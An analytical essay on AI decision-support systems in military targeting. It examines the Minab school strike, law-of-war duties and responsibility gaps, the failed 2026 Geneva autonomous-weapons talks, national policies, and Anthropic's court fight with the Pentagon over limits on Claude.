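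The problem is harder for decision support. If software with quick approval picks wrong targets less often than a slow human staff does, insisting on slow review could mean more dead civilians. The experiments on human review also showed that adding a person can make an accurate system worse. Amoroso and colleagues' fail-safe argument only partly answers this, because a rare catastrophe that a person might prevent has to be weighed against frequent smaller mistakes that the person might add.

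Much of the conflict disappears if the rules treat approving a strike differently from stopping one. Software could pause a strike within a second of detecting a school nearby, while a person would still need five minutes to approve one. Naming who set the weights and keeping good logs take almost no time during an attack, so those conditions needn't prevent anyone from using accurate software.

Delay can still lead to civilian deaths. If the truck's crew is raising its rockets to fire at a town, more people could die during five minutes of checking than in the strike, whereas the same delay would do very little harm if the truck is parked for the night. A commander could write a rule for each situation before the campaign begins, and the log would record which one the officer used.

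## Law, responsibility and international rules

The law of war limits what an armed force may attack, so a commander can't freely choose the rules for a campaign or the weight given to a civilian death. The main legal rules are in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty. The United States hasn't ratified it but accepts its central rules on attacks as customary law, which binds states that never joined the treaty. The rules place duties on people, especially those who plan or decide on attacks, and none of them mentions software.

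### When the facts come from a model

The most basic duty is distinction, which requires attackers to target only fighters and military objectives. A building is a military objective only if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it would bring a definite advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time." In *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis of the Minab strike published by Just Security, Joseph Orenstein points out that this wording requires a current assessment. A model that relies on ten-year-old records can't provide one, even if those records were once accurate.

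If there is doubt about a person, or about a building such as a school or a house, the attacker must presume civilian status. Kumar (2026) notes in *Was the Attack on an Iranian Primary School a War Crime?* that the Pentagon's Law of War Manual has described this duty since a 2023 revision. The treaty doesn't specify how much doubt triggers the presumption, so whoever sets a program's threshold in effect decides. Suppose a well-calibrated program labels every building that scores above 0.7 as military. A building that scores 0.71 has a 29 percent chance of being civilian, which most people would call doubt. But it may carry the same label on the screen as a building that scored 0.99, so the officer may never learn of the doubt.

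The law doesn't require certainty, and human analysts also turn doubtful evidence into firm labels. A program that displayed the 0.71 figure would help an officer apply the presumption.

The proportionality rule forbids an attack if the attacker should expect it to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage. Lawyers judge this by what a reasonable commander would have expected before the attack, not by how many people died. If a commander's expectation came from a model, its legal value depends on whether it was reasonable to trust the model. In Gaza, relying on phone-based estimates of how many people were in a building became much harder to defend after American officers warned that the estimates were badly inaccurate.

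In *Human/Machine(-Learning) Interactions, Human Agency and the International Humanitarian Law Proportionality Standard* (2024), the legal scholar Taylor Kate Woodcock raises a more basic objection to letting software judge proportionality. Woodcock treats proportionality as a practice of legal reasoning, in which people interpret a situation and weigh things that have no common unit. Software that recommends whether an attack is proportionate produces its output differently, so Woodcock concludes it isn't fit for the purpose. Even software that supplies only information can influence how people reason.

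Two attacks on identical fuel depots might each be expected to kill three civilians, but the enemy will start an offensive the next day in one case and sign a ceasefire in the other. A program can take account of the ceasefire only if its inputs or training cover such events. A commander can see that the ceasefire matters without having prepared for it, and can explain why to a lawyer.

Armies already use numbers here, with good reason. Two commanders who reason without them may reach opposite answers on the same facts, which is hard to justify to the people living near the depot. Under Woodcock's argument, estimates can be one input to the reasoning, but a headquarters should not treat a strike as lawful just because the estimate is 15 and the limit is 20.

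The duty to take precautions covers the work behind these judgements. Attackers must do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, choose weapons and methods that reduce civilian harm, and take constant care throughout planning and execution. What is feasible depends on rank as well as the time and resources available. Kumar quotes commentators who argue that a measure beyond a junior officer's authority may be feasible for a senior commander, so the duty to gather information can extend to the top of the chain of command.

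Countries read this duty differently. Australia, France and the Netherlands, among others, take it to require accurate intelligence about protected sites before an attack. Under the American manual, people must act in good faith on the information they have at the time. The American standard could be easier to meet for an officer who sincerely believes a list produced by a program.

Software should also change which precautions count as feasible. If a program can compare old and new satellite pictures of 1,000 sites in an afternoon, a staff that has the program can hardly call the comparison impractical. A headquarters that uses software to multiply its targets also has a weak excuse for lacking the time to check them, since it caused the lack of time. Both points seem to follow from the rule on feasible precautions, though a court might be reluctant to second-guess a commander's timetable.

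*AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle* (Dorsey and Bo, 2025) traces the duty of precaution through the phases of targeting. Using reports from Gaza as a case study, it disputes the common view that decision-support systems are harmless because they only assist people. Dorsey and Bo argue that these systems increasingly help to identify, select and nominate targets. Those steps involve legal judgements, so people may have little meaningful part in such judgements even when a commander makes the final decision. The Israeli army disputes many of the reports, but the argument about the targeting cycle does not depend on them. If a program nominates a house as a target and staff adopt the nomination without examining it, nobody has applied the presumption of civilian status to the house.

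### Minab and the duty to verify

At Minab, several legal protections depended on knowing that the building was a school. Orenstein considers the case for distinction clear, because a working school with classes in session is not a doubtful object. An officer who sincerely believed that the building was an unoccupied part of a naval base would have expected few civilian deaths, so the strike would have passed the proportionality test on its face. A military lawyer who worked from the same outdated label would also have missed the error, which could be found only by checking the label against the building.

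That check was feasible by almost any standard, because American forces could observe the site and unclassified satellite images showed a school. Orenstein therefore treats the failure to verify as a violation separate from hitting a civilian object. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about precautions.

Neither conclusion depends on what AI did. If Maven passed on the old label, Orenstein writes, it didn't create the error but may have given it "a false aura of analytical confidence." Marta Bo, interviewed for the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026), explains that planners who use such platforms choose which datasets feed the recommendations, and that the platforms can flag old data and prompt further checks. She argues that failing to configure these functions properly would itself violate the existing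 duty to take precautions.

The duty of constant care continues after the first missile. Orenstein reports that three hit the compound. After the first, the principal reportedly moved pupils into a prayer room, which the second struck directly. Investigators need to establish whether anyone saw the result of the first strike before releasing the other missiles, or whether all three followed a fixed plan. The choice between the two is also a planning decision, because a program that assigns three missiles to a target at the outset removes the pause for checking that a plan to fire, look and fire again would allow.

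### Mistakes, recklessness and war crimes

A state can break the law of war through a mistake for which no individual is guilty of a war crime. Orenstein doubts that the attack on the school in Minab would support a prosecution under the Rome Statute, the International Criminal Court's treaty, which the United States hasn't joined. The relevant crime in the statute is "intentionally directing attacks against civilian objects." Someone who believed the school was a naval building lacked that intent, and even gross negligence would not amount to it.

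Kumar, who works for Human Rights Watch, argues that customary law also covers recklessness, meaning knowingly taking an unjustifiable risk. In the Stanislav Galić case in 2003, the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that someone "who recklessly attacks civilians acts willfully." More than 100 US-based experts said in April that the Minab strike could be a war crime if those responsible were reckless. Kumar acknowledges that scholars disagree about recklessness and that American military law generally requires a deliberate act. After US forces hit a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015, the military found that some personnel had broken the rules, but said the term "war crimes" was typically reserved for intentional acts.

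Failing to take precautions isn't a war crime by itself, but it can be evidence of a person's state of mind. Bo goes furthest, arguing that the failures at Minab were so plain that it would be hard to argue that the people responsible neither intended an unlawful attack nor consciously accepted the risk of one. This seems too strong as an argument about intent, because careless people often sincerely believe false things. The argument about accepted risk is better, and depends on what each person knew.

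Orenstein wrote in March that commanders were unlikely to be criminally responsible without evidence that someone had specifically warned them of the wrong classification. According to reports in July, senior officers had ignored warnings about old intelligence. Those warnings were general, so they don't show that any commander knew about a school. They could show that commanders knew some of their targets might no longer be military and struck anyway, which is close to recklessness. A prosecutor would have to prove who saw which warning.

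Kumar also sees possible evidence of recklessness in the Pentagon's cuts to its teams for reducing civilian harm. According to a ProPublica investigation that Kumar cites, the department has dismantled 90 percent of these teams. The cuts would help show how an error got through, but to convict someone, a court would need to connect the cuts to that person's decisions about Minab.

The design of a display can also affect who is guilty. An officer who sees no warnings on the entry for a naval building can truthfully say she knew of no risk, while an officer who dismissed a red warning that the entry was old cannot. A military that worried mainly about prosecutions would have a reason to show its officers fewer warnings. The law can discourage this only if it also applies to the people who decided to leave the warnings out.

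### From the approving officer to the state

Orenstein considers dereliction of duty the most realistic charge in an American case. Under Article 92 of the US military code, a prosecutor must prove that a service member had a duty, knew or should have known about it, and failed to perform it through negligence or worse. The prosecutor doesn't have to prove intent to hit a school, but does have to identify a particular person who should have updated or checked the record. An officer whose superiors gave her 30 seconds and trained her to trust the list may not have been negligent.

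The doctrine of command responsibility applies to leaders who fail to prevent or punish crimes by their subordinates. If the officer committed no crime because she didn't know the facts, her commander is not liable under it. A prosecutor would have to rely on the commander's own acts, such as ordering strikes from a list that he knew was unreliable.

The duty of precaution is harder to apply to people who set thresholds and weights. A senior officer who lowers a threshold to get more targets for the next day is fairly clearly helping to plan attacks, so the duty should apply to him. A contractor who set a weight two years ago, without any particular attack in mind, probably wasn't planning one, yet that weight may have affected more strikes than the officer's threshold. Requiring a named commander to approve every such number would also close this legal gap, since the commander does plan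 attacks.

Developers are even further removed. Criminal liability would normally require that an engineer knowingly helped with a crime, which is unlikely when the engineer never sees the targets. Article 92 applies only to uniformed service members, so it doesn't cover a company's staff. Victims could try to sue the company, but American law protects many military suppliers. Under a 1988 Supreme Court decision, *Boyle v. United Technologies*, a contractor can escape liability for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them, and the contractor disclosed the dangers it knew about. It is unclear how a court would apply this test to a learned model, whose behaviour nobody specified precisely.

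The state is responsible for violations by its armed forces whether or not any individual meant to commit them. According to Kumar, it owes full reparation, including compensation and rehabilitation, and must prosecute war crimes by its own forces. State responsibility is the broadest form of responsibility and the easiest to establish in law, but victims have few ways to enforce it. The United States usually makes payments without admitting wrongdoing. Its inquiry into Minab is administrative and is meant to find facts and recommend further action. Kumar argues that this alone can't meet the state's obligations.

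### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in a 2007 article, *Killer Robots*, that nobody could justly be held responsible when a sufficiently autonomous weapon commits a war crime. The programmer couldn't predict what the weapon would do, the commander didn't control it, and punishing a machine makes no sense. Writers call this the responsibility gap.

Decision support can leave a gap in responsibility even though a person approves every strike, because that person may not deserve the blame for a mistake. Suppose an analyst trusts a database, a program copies the database's label, a lawyer trusts the program's output and a commander trusts the lawyer. All three people may have behaved as most of their colleagues would. Punishing the commander because her name is on the form would fill the gap unfairly.

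Critics of Sparrow's argument reply that whoever chose to deploy the system is responsible for the risks they could foresee. This reply works well for known weaknesses. A general who fields a program after tests in which it confused ambulances with troop carriers can't blame the program for doing it again. The reply works less well for errors that no reasonable test would have found, although people don't usually deserve punishment for such accidents, whatever tools they use.

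Minab suggests that much of the gap is older than AI. In 1999, too, an outdated record and a long chain of trusting people could lead to a mass killing for which no individual was guilty. AI can widen the gap by adding links to the chain and making it harder to find out what happened at each one. Better records would help investigators find out what happened, and Bo mentions audit trails that people can't easily alter. Dealing with the long chain needs a legal change, such as making it an offence to approve an attack recklessly or giving a named person a clear duty to keep each target's record current.

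### Why the treaty talks leave out decision support

International negotiations have mostly concerned weapons rather than the software that advises people. They take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty with 128 parties, where a group of government experts has worked on autonomous weapons.

Two drones could use the same image classifier and threshold, but one attacks whatever the classifier reports, while the other sends each report to an officer, who approves it after a few seconds. Only the first falls within the talks, though both may destroy the same vehicles. A state could therefore exempt a weapon from a future treaty by adding an approval step.

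A weapon can also become autonomous without any change to the machine. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) gives the example of the American company Anduril's Altius drones. They can reportedly carry out an entire mission on their own, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still had to decide whether to attack. An order to drop that step would make them autonomous weapons.

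One reason for the narrow scope is that a treaty on every program that informs a strike would cover maps and spreadsheets, and few armed forces would accept it. Another is that the ordinary law of attack already applies to any strike a person approves. Dorsey and Bo nonetheless urge regulators to look beyond autonomous weapons. Regulating programs that nominate people or objects for attack, but not those that calculate fuel, might be a workable compromise. A non-binding declaration on military AI that the United States launched in 2023 covers decision support, which shows that states can agree to discuss it, at least when the result has no legal force.

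### The Geneva conference of November 2026

Negotiators describe the human role in autonomous weapons as "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The phrase combines "judgement", which the United States prefers, with "control", which campaigners prefer. "Context-appropriate" gives each state wide discretion over how much of either it needs. The expert group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026, and the treaty's members met from 16 November for a Review Conference to decide what to do next.

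Most states at the talks wanted to start negotiating a binding treaty. Austria, Brazil, Mexico and four other countries led a push to finish one within a year, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which summarises reporting by the Guardian. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* reported 98 supporters by the middle of the conference, and the Guardian put the number above 100. But the convention works by consensus, so a single state can block a decision.

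The UN talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva collapsed on 21 November, after an all-night session failed to overcome Russian objections. Diplomats could not agree on a specific mandate to negotiate a binding ban, according to *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). The conference instead adopted a mandate "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that may contain no legal obligations. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the weak result to opposition from big arms producers, including the United States and Russia.

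The supporters could negotiate outside the convention, as other governments did for the treaties banning landmines and cluster munitions. They could then adopt a treaty without Russian or American consent, but it would not bind two of the armed forces it most concerns. Even the treaty they sought would probably not have covered Maven or Lavender, because people approve the strikes.

### American, British and Chinese policy

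The main American policy is Directive 3000.09, last revised in January 2023. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. American diplomats said in 2016 that the phrase was deliberately flexible because the right level depends on the weapon and its surroundings. According to Lawfare, the directive only determines which systems need an extra senior review, though many people believe it bans certain weapons.

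Like the treaty talks, the directive doesn't clearly cover programs that recommend targets to an operator. It classifies weapons by who selects the target, and these programs don't clearly fit any category. Just Security argues that the Pentagon should address them, since the Iran war showed that AI already advises on steps before and after a weapon fires. The limits of the semi-autonomous category are also unclear. A semi-autonomous weapon may attack only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. If an operator selects a formation of tanks and it scatters before the drones arrive, the directive doesn't specify whether the drones may search for each tank separately.

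On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days. The order was part of what *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle* (Freedberg, 2026) calls a sweeping revision of Biden-era guardrails. The deadline fell on 3 September, but the Pentagon doesn't appear to have published a new version. A week after the order, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator, wrote to Hegseth asking, among other things, how the new directive would prevent friendly fire caused by targeting recommendations from decision-support systems. The current categories barely address this danger.

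Michael Horowitz, whose experiments measured automation bias, helped to update the directive as a Pentagon official. He told NOTUS that he worries less than others about possible changes because he trusts the military to want reliable weapons (*The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*). He would like Congress to write the human role in decisions about force into law. A statute would be harder to loosen than a directive, which a defence secretary can rewrite. Meanwhile, the Pentagon is setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command, which Hegseth proposed in October. Two months later, an internal memo set near-term deadlines for it (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

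British policy is broader in that it also covers software that never controls a weapon. *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, a 2022 policy paper from the Ministry of Defence, calls for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets, and allows people to provide it by setting a weapon's limits in advance. JSP 936, a further set of rules issued in 2024, applies to AI throughout the armed forces. It requires each defence organisation to name a senior officer responsible for its AI, so there should be someone to ask about an algorithm's threshold.

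China has supported a ban on only a very narrow class of weapons. Its 2022 working paper for the Geneva talks describes unacceptable systems as lethal, free of human involvement throughout their operation, impossible to stop once started, indiscriminate, and able to learn beyond what people expect. Few armed forces would want a weapon they couldn't switch off, so a ban on weapons with all of these features would forbid almost nothing that anyone plans to build.

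### Limits set by AI companies

Companies can also restrict military use through their contracts. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over the company's limits on Claude has tested how far such restrictions hold. After Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms in February, Hegseth declared Claude a supply-chain risk under two laws, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

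Courts have split over the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic. In August a federal judge in San Francisco, Rita Lin, struck down one of the two designations as unlawful retaliation for the company's views on AI safety. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that Lin also blocked Trump's government-wide ban on Anthropic and Hegseth's order that military contractors stop doing business with it. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation two to one, which keeps Claude out of the Pentagon's own systems.

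The majority accepted that Anthropic meant well, but held that a supplier's power to alter how a product works can be a risk whatever its motives. The judges worried that a heavily restricted model might shut down in the middle of an operation. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law wasn't meant for a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions," as ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. It warns that companies now risk punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before* that it would probably agree to rehear the case.

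Voters can remove a government but not a company's directors, so it is odd for a supplier to decide which lawful operations an army may carry out. But a supplier that believes its product is too unreliable for a task is ordinarily expected to say so, and Anthropic says that AI is not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons. Trump's June memorandum tries to address the practical concern by barring companies from disabling models that the military has deployed (Constantin, 2026, *Trump signs memo putting 'most advanced AI' into military hands*).

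Anthropic's ban covered autonomous warfare, so Claude could help to rank targets in Iran without breaking it. The company's limits would therefore have done little to protect people on a target list that an officer approves. Diplomats in Geneva had set much the same limits.

The appeals court's reasoning may still affect who is held responsible when decision-support models cause harm. Anthropic told the judges that it had no remote switch to turn Claude off. The judges answered that Anthropic still shapes the model's behaviour by training each new version. If that is a good reason for the Pentagon to distrust a developer, the family of someone killed because of a model's bad advice could use it to argue that the developer shares responsibility for the death.
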